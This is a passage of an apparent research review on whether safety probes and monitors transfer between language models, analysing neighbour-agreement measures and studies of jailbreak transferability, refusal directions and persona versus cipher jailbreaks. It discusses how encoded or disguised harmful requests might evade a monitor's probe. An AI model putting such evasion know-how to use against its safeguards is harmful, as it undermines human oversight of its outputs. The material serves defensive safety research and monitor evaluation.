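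If prompts behave like these molecules, testing a transferred probe on a close relative of the original model would be misleading. The two models could agree strongly on strange prompts because they share an architecture, while a model with a different architecture might not agree with them.

### Full agreement with a useless probe

Agreement between models is evidence about a probe only if the models agree about something the probe needs. Suppose there are four pairs of substances. The two substances in each pair consist of the same atoms joined in different ways, and at room temperature one is a liquid and the other a gas. Suppose also that two models have never seen such substances and record only the number of atoms in each molecule, on different scales.

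| Liquid | Gas | Atoms | Position of both in A | Position of both in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | Dimethyl ether | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Acetone | Methyl vinyl ether | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Propanol | Methoxyethane | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Propylamine | Trimethylamine | 13 | 13 | 39 |

With k = 1, each substance's nearest neighbour is its partner in both models, so the mutual kNN score is 1.00, against a chance level of 1/7. All distances in B are three times those in A, so CKA and distance correlation are also 1. Multiplying by three would map A to B exactly.

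A probe for "liquid" must give the same answer for ethanol and dimethyl ether because they have the same position, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other. The same holds for each pair, so any probe on either model gets four of the eight molecules right, which is no better than guessing. The probe transfers perfectly from A to B, but it can't tell which molecules are liquid in either model.

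The same problem could arise with prompts if two models represented only the length or language of an unfamiliar request. Real models would seldom lose all other information, but they could lose the distinction a monitor needs. A neighbour score on unusual inputs therefore needs an accompanying test of whether the activations still carry the property of interest.

### The expectation of divergence

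Others expect models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, the paper that found more neighbour overlap for frequent words, argues that if an input is far out of distribution, "we can hardly expect any non-trivial alignment." This is a remark in the introduction, offered as an extreme case, and the experiments do not test it. It does follow naturally from the paper's model of signal, bias and noise, which has this form:

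activation = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z lists which attributes an input has, such as "animal" or "striped", and is the same for every model. M lists the weight a particular model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A turns the result into that model's activation vector, and η is the noise. As an input becomes less familiar, η grows until it hides the shared attributes. If the noise in two models is independent, their neighbour lists then overlap only by chance.

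The errors need not be independent, though, and this could reconcile the two predictions. Suppose that we have already mapped two models into one space, and that the variation in each model's activations has three parts: S from attributes that both models capture, C from errors they share, and E from errors of their own. The correlation between the models is

r = (S + C)/(S + C + E)

| Case | S | C | E | r |
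|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, separate errors | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar inputs, shared errors | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The second row is divergence and the third is collapse. A probe for a real attribute fails in both, but the correlation in collapse is the same as in the familiar case. Shared architecture is one possible source of C, which would fit the grouping that Edamadaka and colleagues found on OMol25. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* leaves pairs of models from the same family out of its word experiment because similar training data makes their errors highly correlated.

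For its claim about far out-of-distribution inputs, the paper cites a detector as an application. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, built that detector from CLIP, a model with one part for images and another for text, trained together so that a picture lands near its caption. It compares a new image with two sets of text labels, the names of known classes and a set of "negative" labels chosen to be unlike them:

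score = (sum over known labels of e^(similarity/τ)) / (the same sum over known and negative labels together)

The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the score. An image closer to the negative labels gets a low score and is flagged as unfamiliar. Kim and Hwang also continued CLIP's training so that images of known classes moved closer to their text labels. They report better detection than earlier methods with ImageNet as the familiar data.

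The detector therefore relies on whether an image matches known labels inside one jointly trained model. It does not compare an input's neighbours in two independently trained models. Its success shows that unfamiliar images fit the known labels poorly, but not whether separate models scatter those images or all place them in the same wrong spot.

### Disagreement between models as a warning

Other detectors do use disagreement between separately trained models. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the one closest to neighbour agreement in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*. For each image, they took the 50 ImageNet training images nearest to it in CLIP's image encoder and measured how many were also among the 50 nearest in two other vision models, DINOv2 and a classifier. They then trained a small network to predict this overlap from one model's activation alone, so that a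 user wouldn't have to run all three.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, predicted and measured overlap correlated at 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which model supplied the activation. A network given only CLIP's activations also predicted the overlap among three other models, with a correlation of 0.58. So how much the models agree on an image depends partly on the image itself, as Saha and colleagues found for sentences.

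When Ma and colleagues added random noise to images, the neighbours from the three models had fewer and fewer examples in common. Edamadaka and colleagues report the opposite for molecules. But the predictor also became unreliable, with its correlation falling from 0.73 under light noise to 0.39 under the heaviest, so a warning system of this kind is weakest on the inputs furthest from its training data.

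The link between disagreement and mistakes was also weak. Ma and colleagues trained probes on CLIP for nine image collections and compared each image's measured disagreement with the error in the probe's predicted probabilities. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.18. Leaving ties aside, this means that for two images picked at random, the one the models disagree on more also has the larger error about 59% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. The correlation was highest for photographs of food (0.32) and lowest for car models and satellite images (0.09 each). Telling car models apart requires fine distinctions and satellite images look unlike ordinary photographs, and both difficulties apply to dangerous prompts.

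An earlier method in the same family, *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023), counts how many of an input's neighbours stay the same across several models and uses the count to judge how well later tools will work on that input. Other detectors compare the models' predictions. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines several different interatomic potentials and reports that its uncertainty score rises roughly in line with the prediction error across classes of material. Disagreement between models' predictions can therefore be informative even in the field where Edamadaka and colleagues found collapse.

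These methods work because models are trained to agree where data is plentiful but remain free to differ elsewhere. Collapse breaks that assumption. If a shared design pushes all the models to the same wrong answer, they don't disagree and the detector flags nothing. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in systems that learn by trial and error, therefore treats disagreement as a proxy for a model's uncertainty, not as a complete test for anomalies.

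Measuring an input's distance from familiar ones may catch unusual inputs that disagreement between models misses. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, describes how Li and Walsh mapped seven interatomic potentials onto one common space. New structures that lay further from that space tended to be more novel, and this distance picked out structures unlike the training data. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* adds that the researchers used anchor points to line up the seven models, and that the common space kept known trends from the periodic table.

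Several models placed the OMol25 molecules far from familiar materials, even though the models arranged the molecules similarly. An alarm based on distance from familiar inputs could therefore catch inputs that an alarm based on disagreement between models would miss. The distance alarm would still need a new cut-off for each model, and it would do little to catch a dangerous prompt with ordinary wording.

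The review also describes PROBE, another alternative to disagreement, which uses one model's activations to estimate whether a prediction is reliable. On large test sets and two architectures, it did this better than disagreement within an ensemble, and its advantage grew with more expressive models. This suggests that a reliability probe on the new model may be more useful to a safety team than comparing that model with the old one.

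### Telling collapse from divergence

A researcher can separate the two cases by measuring neighbour agreement on the unfamiliar inputs and training a new probe on each model separately, with labelled examples of those inputs. The probe must be new because an old one can fail even when the activations still encode the property, if they encode it in a direction that the old probe does not measure.

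| | New probes work on both models | New probes fail on both models |
|---|---|---|
| High neighbour agreement | Shared knowledge; transfer is plausible | Collapse |
| Low neighbour agreement | Both carry the property but arrange inputs differently; test transfer directly | Divergence |

We can't tell from the energy errors on OMol25 which column those molecules belong in. The errors come from an output layer fitted to materials, which may predict badly even when the activations still contain useful chemical information. Similarly, Klabunde and colleagues found that replacing the last layer of image classifiers made their predictions more alike. Training a new linear layer on each model to predict the energies of OMol25 molecules would show how much useful information the supposedly collapsed activations still contain.

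If all the dangerous examples in the probe test come from one source, a new probe may learn that source's style, which would put a collapsed pair of models in the wrong column. Holding out a whole source for testing reduces this risk. The researcher could also match dangerous and harmless prompts on length and topic, as the liquids and gases example matches substances on their atoms.

A restricted shuffle, like the one described earlier for harmful prompts, would show whether a crude feature accounts for the neighbour score. For molecules, it would swap structures only within groups of similar size and composition. If agreement is no higher than the shuffled level and new probes also fail, the two results together are much stronger evidence of collapse than either alone.

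### How far molecules can stand in for prompts

The switch from inorganic crystals to molecules is drastic, because many of the potentials were trained on no organic molecules. A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about almost every subject that appears in a dangerous request. Language models are also far larger than most of these networks, many of which have fewer than 40 million parameters. A plainly worded question about a pathogen is probably more like a rare material in OMat24 than a molecule in OMol25, so collapse seems less likely for such a question.

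Edamadaka and colleagues gave language models the same small molecules as SMILES strings and in a more unusual format, lists of atomic coordinates. For SMILES strings, the language models' representations aligned strongly with those of models built to read such strings. The researchers describe the language models' representations of the coordinates as close to noise. General chemistry knowledge did not help when the models could not decode the format.

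A harmful request hidden in a cipher or a string of odd characters could have the same effect on a monitor. The model might also fail to interpret the request, in which case the missed alarm would matter less. The more worrying prompts are those the model can answer but represents in a way the monitor cannot read.

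## Jailbreaks that work on more than one model

A jailbreak written for one language model sometimes works on another. If both models fail because they represent the prompt in the same way, shared failures are indirect evidence that models agree about adversarial inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether models that agree more on which prompts are nearest neighbours also fail on more of the same jailbreaks. They compared neighbours only on ordinary prompts, so their results may not show whether models agree on which jailbreaks are similar.

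### How the study measured transfer and similarity

The study covers 20 open-weight chat models (seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen) with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The jailbreaks come from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which makes 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, producing about two million responses. A judge model scored each response from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for one that fully helps with the harmful request.

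Angell and colleagues call a prompt's average score over the ten responses its strength, and they count the prompt as a success if its highest score reaches 0.5. Ten responses are better than one, because nearly a fifth of prompts received both a 0 and a 1 from the judge. But the success label is still noisy, because a prompt that works 7% of the time has about an even chance of working at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52), so it may get the same label as one that always works. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that ten responses are nowhere near enough to catch rare failures.

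Angell and colleagues tested transfer from a source model to a target model by asking whether a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each prompt that succeeded on the target is paired with each prompt that failed, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the successful prompt was stronger on the source, with ties counted as half.

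| Prompt | Strength on source | Success on target |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | Yes |
| Q | 0.7 | No |
| R | 0.4 | Yes |
| S | 0.2 | No |
| T | 0.1 | No |

In this example, two successes and three failures make six pairs. P was stronger than all three failures and R was stronger than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means ranking the prompts by strength on the source puts every success above every failure, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

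AUROC can be high even when most jailbreaks fail to transfer. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are equally strong on the source model and the rest have no effect on it. If only 100 prompts succeed on the target model, all of them from the strong group, the AUROC is 0.95 even though 90% of the strong prompts failed on the target. This matters here because Angell said the jailbreaks' success rate was fairly low.

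To measure the similarity between two models, they used the first 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, 80% of the way through each model's layers, and compared each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the two models. Their score is the intersection-over-union, calculated once over all the neighbour links, so the formula given earlier converts it exactly to the share of neighbours in common. The score rarely exceeded 0.5, which corresponds to two-thirds of neighbours in common, compared with a score of 0.005 by chance.

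The 100 nearest of 10,000 prompts are the nearest 1%, the same share as in the original picture-and-caption experiment, and agreement between models at that scale can be mainly about broad topics. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% layer because it predicted transfer best, which tends to make the link between similarity and transfer look stronger than it would in new data.

### The pattern across pairs

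The 20 models form 190 distinct pairs, or 380 if each direction of transfer counts separately. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions, and the similarity score is the same in both. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer. Among less similar pairs, transfer varied widely and was sometimes as strong as between similar models. In the talk, Angell called the correlation loose. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

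Finding no highly similar pairs with weak transfer is less surprising if few pairs are highly similar. For example, if 10% of all pairs had weak transfer, 15 pairs were highly similar, and the two properties were unrelated, there would be a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that none of the 15 had weak transfer.

That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but each model appears in 19 of them. One model that resists most jailbreaks and also has unusual neighbours would shift a tenth of the points. The evidence is therefore closer to 20 observations than to 190. A standard way to allow for this is to shuffle the model names in the similarity table, leave the transfer table alone and recompute the correlation. Repeating this many times gives the range of correlations to expect if similarity and transfer were unrelated.

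The tighter trend comes from far fewer pairs, just 15, because only six of the models have at least 14 billion parameters. Three of those six are Llama models with 70 billion parameters each, and two are Qwen models.

Averaging the two directions of transfer also removes any asymmetry between a well-defended model and a weakly defended one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports that prompts written against a better-defended model can fail on that model but still work on a less defended one.

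### Ordinary prompts on one side, jailbreaks on the other

Angell and colleagues left harmful prompts out of the similarity score so that it would not depend on refusal mechanisms, which respond only to sensitive content. Their result therefore links agreement on ordinary prompts to shared failures on jailbreaks. It does not show that two models give a jailbreak the same neighbours.

A listener at the talk asked why the study measured similarity on ordinary prompts instead of the harmful ones. The listener argued that the same model before and after it learns to refuse would have nearly the same neighbours on ordinary prompts but refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but argued that ordinary prompts are a weaker measure of similarity for this purpose, so finding a correlation with transfer is a stronger result.

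His argument holds for the claim that general similarity is related to transfer, but a monitor depends on how models represent the jailbreaks themselves. The counterexample also suggests why no similar pair had weak transfer. All 20 models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the sample contained no pair like the one the listener described, which might have been an exception.

A jailbreak's success on two models also doesn't show that they represent it similarly. One model may answer because it represents the prompt as an ordinary story, while the other may represent the harmful content clearly and answer anyway. A harmfulness probe might then catch the prompt only in the second model. Conversely, two models could represent a jailbreak almost identically but respond differently because one has a lower threshold for refusing. The robust image classifiers described earlier likewise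 had similar neighbours but made different predictions.

So a safety team can't tell from a high rate of shared failure whether an old probe will work on a new model. But a high rate is a reason to include the old probe, and the jailbreaks that worked on the old model, in the first tests of the new one.

### Family, training data and safety training

Models from the same family tended to be more similar than models from different families. Angell said this was expected, because models in a family may share training data or have learned from one another's outputs. They probably share much of their safety training too. If any of these also makes them fail on the same jailbreaks, similarity and transfer will be correlated even if neighbours have no effect on transfer.

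The 20 models form 57 pairs within families and 133 across them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pairs within families average 0.45 in similarity and 0.85 in AUROC, while pairs across families average 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose also that within each group the two measures are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation over all 190 pairs would still be 0.59. Someone who knew each model's family could then predict transfer just as well without measuring neighbours.

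Shuffling the names only within families can separate these explanations. Pairs from the same family remain so after the shuffle, so the baseline keeps any correlation that comes from family membership. This works for the full set of 20 models. But the six large models allow only 12 such shuffles (3! × 1! × 2!), so the p-value can't be below 1/12, however strong the trend. Family membership could therefore still explain the tighter trend among large models.

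Shared training data could also explain similarity between models from different families. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and may also use answers from the same leading models. Under the Platonic representation hypothesis, this is part of how models converge rather than a competing cause. But if shared data explains both the shared neighbours and the shared failures, neither may extend to a model trained on very different data.

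Some direct evidence supports an explanation based on refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined jailbreaks that add an optimised string of characters to a request. It found that transfer depended on how the request and the string affected a model's activations along a direction associated with refusing. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly. Two models may therefore share a failure because their safety training produced similar refusal behaviour, even if they arrange ordinary topics differently. This evidence covers only one type of jailbreak and could be less relevant to jailbreaks written in fluent prose.

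Similar ability is another possible cause. The judge gives a high score only to a response that helps, so a model can "resist" a jailbreak by failing to understand it. Suppose half of the prompts are so garbled that they score zero on every model. The other half all have some strength on the source, and 20% of them succeed on the target, regardless of their strength. The AUROC would then be 0.78, because strength on the source still separates the garbled prompts from the rest. Two models with the same ability to read garbled text would have a higher AUROC than two with different abilities. Removing most of this effect would require calculating the AUROC separately for each strategy.

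Angell and colleagues also report that further training that made one model more similar to another increased jailbreak transfer between them. But such training changes the model's behaviour as well as which inputs it represents as similar.

In the talk, Angell raised the possibility that similarity is a proxy for some other cause. The abstract of the final paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), is more definite, presenting transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training." The correlation is compatible with that explanation but does not rule out safety training, because models with similar representations also tend to have similar safety training.

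### Same behaviour with different neighbours

Two models can fail on exactly the same inputs even if they disagree about which inputs are similar. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple kind of network, in which the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. If a second network has transformed activations and its weights compensate for the transformation, every input produces the same output in both networks. Any attack made through the input therefore works equally well on each.

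Transforming one model's representations into another's can change which prompts are closest together. Suppose model A represents each of three prompts with two numbers, whose sum determines how readily it complies. Model B multiplies the first number by ten and gives it a tenth of the weight. It complies as readily as model A with each prompt, but the prompts are ten times further apart on the first number, so a different pair may be closest.

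| Prompt | Position in A | Position in B | Output in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Y | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Z | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |

The nearest neighbour of prompt X is Y in model A and Z in model B, so with k = 1 the models disagree about the neighbours of X, even though they would respond identically to every jailbreak. Models trained on similar data for similar purposes may also come close to behaving identically, and text jailbreaks would then transfer between them regardless of how they arrange prompts internally.

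Similarity in behaviour may be enough to predict which models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it to make this prediction for 79 models from 24 providers. If behaviour predicts shared failures as well as neighbour overlap does, those failures would be even weaker evidence that models share neighbours. Comparing the two predictors on the same models and jailbreaks would help settle this.

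Attacks made through images or directly on activations transfer less well. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on activations mostly failed to transfer, except between models whose representations were closely aligned. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), image attacks transferred only partly, even between models that started from identical weights and had overlapping training data. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of Gupta and colleagues' work, likens image attacks to attacks on activations because each model converts images into activations in its own way.

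These failures are not evidence against neighbour agreement. If model B's activations are a rotated copy of model A's, every input has the same neighbours in both. But a change that pushes A's activations towards compliance pushes B's in an arbitrary direction. For a random rotation of vectors with 4,096 numbers, Gupta and colleagues' formula implies that the effect on B is on average about 1% as large as the effect on A, and is as likely to reduce compliance as to increase it.

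### Natural-language and encoded jailbreaks

The final version of the study by Angell and colleagues adds a comparison of broad types of jailbreak. Persona jailbreaks, which are written in ordinary language, transferred between models far more often than cipher jailbreaks, which encode the request. Angell and colleagues interpret this as evidence that natural-language jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in representations that models share, while encoded ones depend on the quirks of a particular model.

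*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports an earlier comparison in which natural-language jailbreaks developed on the open model Vicuna transferred more readily than optimised strings to every model tested except GPT-3.5. The thesis attributes this to the natural-language prompts exploiting similar vulnerabilities in models trained on similar data. Like ciphers, optimised strings lack ordinary meaning, so both results suggest that jailbreaks which work through meaning are more likely to work on more than one model.

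How often a type of jailbreak transfers also depends on how often it works. If a type succeeds on 40% of requests in each of two unrelated models, 40% of the prompts that work on one will also work on the other by chance. For a type that succeeds on 5% of requests, the figure is 5%. Angell said in the talk that persona-based jailbreaks were probably the most successful type, so they would transfer more often even if models shared no weakness to them. A fairer measure would divide the transfer rate by the type's ordinary success rate on the second model. A value of 1 would mean that a prompt's success on the first model gives no information about whether it will work on the second.

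Encoded jailbreaks also depend on whether a model can decode them. Angell noted that a model may not understand a heavily disguised request, in which case it gives no useful answer and the judge records the jailbreak as a failure. Such a prompt could work on one model and fail on another because the models differ in decoding ability, rather than in safety training or how they represent harm.

Reusing an older model's probe on a newer model is risky for encoded prompts that only the newer model can decode, because the older model's activations may contain little information about the harm. Both models can usually interpret the request in a natural-language jailbreak, so the probe could transfer.

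In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from a model's activations on one class of jailbreaks and found that it could make other classes less effective, even when their wording was quite different. This suggests that several types of jailbreak act through a common mechanism within a model. If so, an encoded jailbreak could fail to transfer because the second model cannot decode it, even though both models have the mechanism it exploits. That would complicate the division between shared and model-specific weaknesses. The finding concerns jailbreaks within one model, so it does not show whether two models represent them alike.

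The comparison between jailbreak types does not yet cover some important kinds of model. All 20 models in the study date from 2024 and process only text. In their 2025 version, Angell and colleagues say they did not test several designs, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. If newer models are better at decoding, encoded jailbreaks could transfer more often. Better safety training could also make persona-based jailbreaks fail on every model.

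### Measuring neighbours on the jailbreaks themselves

The next step is to compute neighbour overlap on the 10,329 jailbreaks. This would take much less compute than generating two million responses, because each model would process each prompt only once. But an ordinary mutual kNN score on these prompts would be misleading.

Each of the 33 strategies applies much the same wording or format to 313 requests. If two models agree only on which strategy produced each prompt, their score under the group formula given earlier is 10/312, or 0.032, at k = 10. The score expected by chance for the full set is 10/10,328, or just under 0.001, so agreement on strategy alone gives a score about 33 times chance.

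The models could instead agree only on the underlying request. Each request appears in 33 prompts, one for each strategy, so each prompt shares its request with 32 others. At k = 10 the score would be 10/32, or 0.31. At k = 100, the value Angell and colleagues used for ordinary prompts, both lists would include all 32 of those prompts, and the other 68 places on each list would be random.

| What the two models agree on | Score at k = 10 | Score at k = 100 |
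|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| The strategy only | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| The request only | 0.31 | 0.32 |

At k = 100, the score cannot distinguish models that agree on the jailbreak strategy from models that agree on the underlying request. This matters for monitoring because models that sort jailbreaks only by strategy might support a detector for known strategies, but not one that recognises what somebody is asking for. At k = 10, a model that sorted the prompts by strategy and one that sorted them by request would share no neighbours, even though both arrangements make sense.

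Shuffling within each strategy, as with the restricted shuffle for harmful prompts, removes agreement on the template. It is simpler to score each strategy separately, comparing its 313 prompts only with one another. Chance is then 10/312 for every strategy, and a score above that means the models also agree on something about the requests. A researcher could use the 33 scores to check whether models share more failures, relative to each strategy's success rate, on the strategies where they agree more about neighbours.

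Refusals would still be a problem because Angell and colleagues read the activation at the last token before the response begins, where a model may already represent whether it will refuse. Suppose two models answer the same 40 of the 313 prompts and refuse the other 273, and each model separates the prompts it will answer from those it will refuse. Even if the models otherwise arrange the 40 in unrelated ways, those prompts would score 10/39, or 0.26, which is eight times chance. The neighbour agreement would then be a result of the shared failures and could not explain them.

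To avoid this circularity, the researcher could shuffle only among prompts that have the same strategy and the same outcomes in both models. As a further check, the researcher could average the activations over the tokens of the request, at a layer before refusal becomes detectable. Encoded prompts would need separate treatment, because their tokens may reveal little about the request until the model has decoded it.

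## Harmful and dangerous-capability requests after safety training

No published study appears to report how many nearest neighbours separately developed language models share on harmful requests. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement, a comparison of how 20 open models arrange a set of harmful prompts. Agreement was high among ten models from several developers but very low between those ten and a second group built on Mistral-7B.

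### Twenty models on harmful prompts

Wertheizer's group used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. Like Koepke and colleagues' test on ImageNet, it ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. The group applied it to harmful prompts, using activations from a middle layer and distances based on the angle between activation vectors. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

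| Model or group | RSA with the Mistral family | RSA with the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral family (7 models) | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Llama-2, Llama-3, Vicuna, Orca-2, Yi, Baichuan2, Falcon, Phi-2, Qwen, StableLM | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| DeepSeek | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Gemma | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| InternLM2 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

Since every prompt is harmful, two models cannot score high just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. They have to agree to some extent about which harmful requests are alike. Some of the agreement among the ten models comes from shared ancestry, because Vicuna and Orca-2 are derived from Llama models. But without the three pairs among Llama-2, Vicuna and Orca-2, the other 42 pairs still average 0.76.

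The gap between the two groups is harder to explain. Llama-2 scored 0.70 with Falcon but only 0.11 with Mistral-7B, even though its design is much closer to Mistral-7B's. Wertheizer and colleagues describe pairs from different families as scoring 0.20 or less. That is true of pairs that span the two groups, but not of all pairs among the ten models, since Llama-3 and Qwen scored 0.72.

The gap might come from how the researchers read the activations. Elsewhere in the paper they use the activation at the last token of the prompt. If they did so here, that activation may have reflected mostly formatting or prompt length in some models and mostly meaning in others. The models would then fall into two groups for reasons unrelated to harm. Running the same comparison on harmless prompts would test this, since such an artefact should produce the same two groups. It would also show whether models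 agree less on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, which we can't tell from the harmful-prompt scores alone.

RSA is also a weak measure of agreement on near neighbours. The paper takes its training prompts from AdvBench, a collection of 520 blunt harmful instructions. These form 134,940 pairs, of which at most 4% link a prompt to one of its ten nearest neighbours. If two models' distances were equally well correlated at every scale, an RSA of 0.77 would correspond to about four shared neighbours out of ten, and an RSA of 0.12 would correspond to about 0.4 shared neighbours, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. This is a rough guide at best, because agreement on broad topics alone could also produce a high RSA.

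Other measures in the paper give different results for some pairs of models. A linear map from Mistral-7B's activations explained 100% of the variance in InternLM2's, although their RSA was only 0.15. The 100% is weak evidence of similarity, because a linear map with thousands of adjustable weights for each output can fit a few hundred prompts almost perfectly even if the models are unrelated. Such a map also need not preserve which prompts are closest to each other.

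### Similarity on harmful prompts and shared failures

Wertheizer and colleagues also checked whether models with more similar representations of harmful prompts fail on the same optimised attack strings. Within model families, similarity measured by CKA had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the attack transfer rate. Across families, greater similarity went with less transfer, with a correlation of −0.34 using CKA and −0.69 using RSA.

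Differences in how well the models resist attack probably explain much of this. NeuralChat, a Mistral derivative, failed on 72% of the strings developed on Mistral-7B and 72% of those developed on Llama-2, though its RSA was 0.96 with Mistral-7B and 0.09 with Llama-2. Llama-3 failed on at most 1% of the strings from any source. The within-family figure is based on 26 pairs, 15 of them from the Mistral family. Those 15 have the highest CKA, and all show more transfer than the other 11. That ordering alone would produce a correlation of about 0.73, even if similarity and transfer were unrelated within each group.

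This is a further reason for caution about the pattern that Angell and colleagues found with ordinary prompts.

### Two predictions about safety training

Harmful requests differ from merely rare inputs because developers deliberately train models on them. After training a model on general text, a developer trains it on many harmful requests paired with refusals or careful answers. This can change how the model represents these requests, and each developer uses its own examples and policy on what to refuse.

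*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families with 56 jailbreak techniques and found significant differences in robustness between families. The later stages of training also noticeably affected robustness, as did distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The tests measured behaviour, so they don't show how the models arrange prompts internally.

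Safety training could raise or lower neighbour agreement. Models should agree more about the split between harmful and harmless requests if every developer trains its model to separate them, but less about which harmful requests resemble each other if developers set that boundary in different places.

Suppose a comparison set holds 200 harmful prompts, and two models each refuse 150 of them and answer 50. Suppose also that, in each model, a prompt's ten neighbours are drawn at random from the other prompts that the model treated the same way. If the models make identical decisions, they share about 10% of their neighbours. If their decisions are unrelated, they share about 5%, the level expected by chance, so a difference in refusal policy can remove all the agreement that refusal creates.

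Results from the ten models in Wertheizer's larger group count against the second prediction. Different developers trained the models separately, yet their rankings of harmful prompts correlate at 0.67 or more. Differences in safety training evidently did not disrupt how the models arrange these prompts, at least at the level of broad topics such as hacking and weapons. Some of this agreement may come from words the prompts share, and testing untrained copies of the models would show whether it does.

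These correlations are still lower than the 0.94 to 0.98 that Koepke and colleagues found for image captions. Safety training could explain the difference, but so could the shorter texts, the different models or the choice of layer.

Researchers could easily measure neighbour overlap on a larger scale. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) recorded the activations of 23 models for 16,135 short descriptions of actions, spread over ten moral categories. The models range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters and include base, instruction-tuned and safeguard models. With a set like this, a researcher could compare neighbours within each category, so that agreement about the categories wouldn't raise the score.

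### The split between harmful and harmless requests

Studies of the internals of individual models offer much better evidence for a shared split. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in chat models' activations that largely controls whether they refuse. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues then found that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions.

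In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a split between harmful and harmless prompts in 12 small models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family supplied three versions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and one that other people had modified to remove its refusals. In each model, he fitted a direction using 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. He then tested it on other prompts, including two more collections of harmful requests and 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

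Across the 12 models, the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.982 and a minimum of 0.970. Base models did about as well as instruction-tuned ones, so the separation seems to come largely from training on general text rather than from safety training. The versions without refusals scored within 0.003 of the instruction-tuned models, which fits Zhao's finding that models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse.

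Llorente-Saguer had to remove the punctuation at the end of each prompt before fitting anything, because every AdvBench instruction ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca ones did. A classifier that checked only for a final full stop would have had an AUROC above 0.99. A neighbour comparison on the same two collections would have the same flaw, because two models could agree on which prompts belong together by both representing the final full stop.

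How a researcher reads the activations also affects the result. In the instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a direction based on the largest activations across the whole prompt with one based on the last token. The two were about 73° apart at the same layer, though both separated the prompts well. The layer matters too. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. Neighbour lists from two layers of the same model may therefore reflect different things, so a study that compares models needs to match both the layer and the reading method.

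Refusal may also involve several directions rather than one, as Tom Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025. Llorente-Saguer's results at the last token are compatible with this, since a second direction at right angles to the first still separated the prompts with an average AUROC of 0.780. Across the whole prompt, its AUROC was only 0.598, so the signal there was more concentrated in the first direction. Two models could weight these directions differently, which would change which refused prompts lie close together.

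The split appears across languages as well as models. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a refusal direction found with English prompts also works in other languages within the same model. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that a refusal direction can also be transferred from one model family to another, and that it keeps almost its full effect if the map between the models was fitted on similar prompts.

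### Why an accurate probe need not mean matching neighbours

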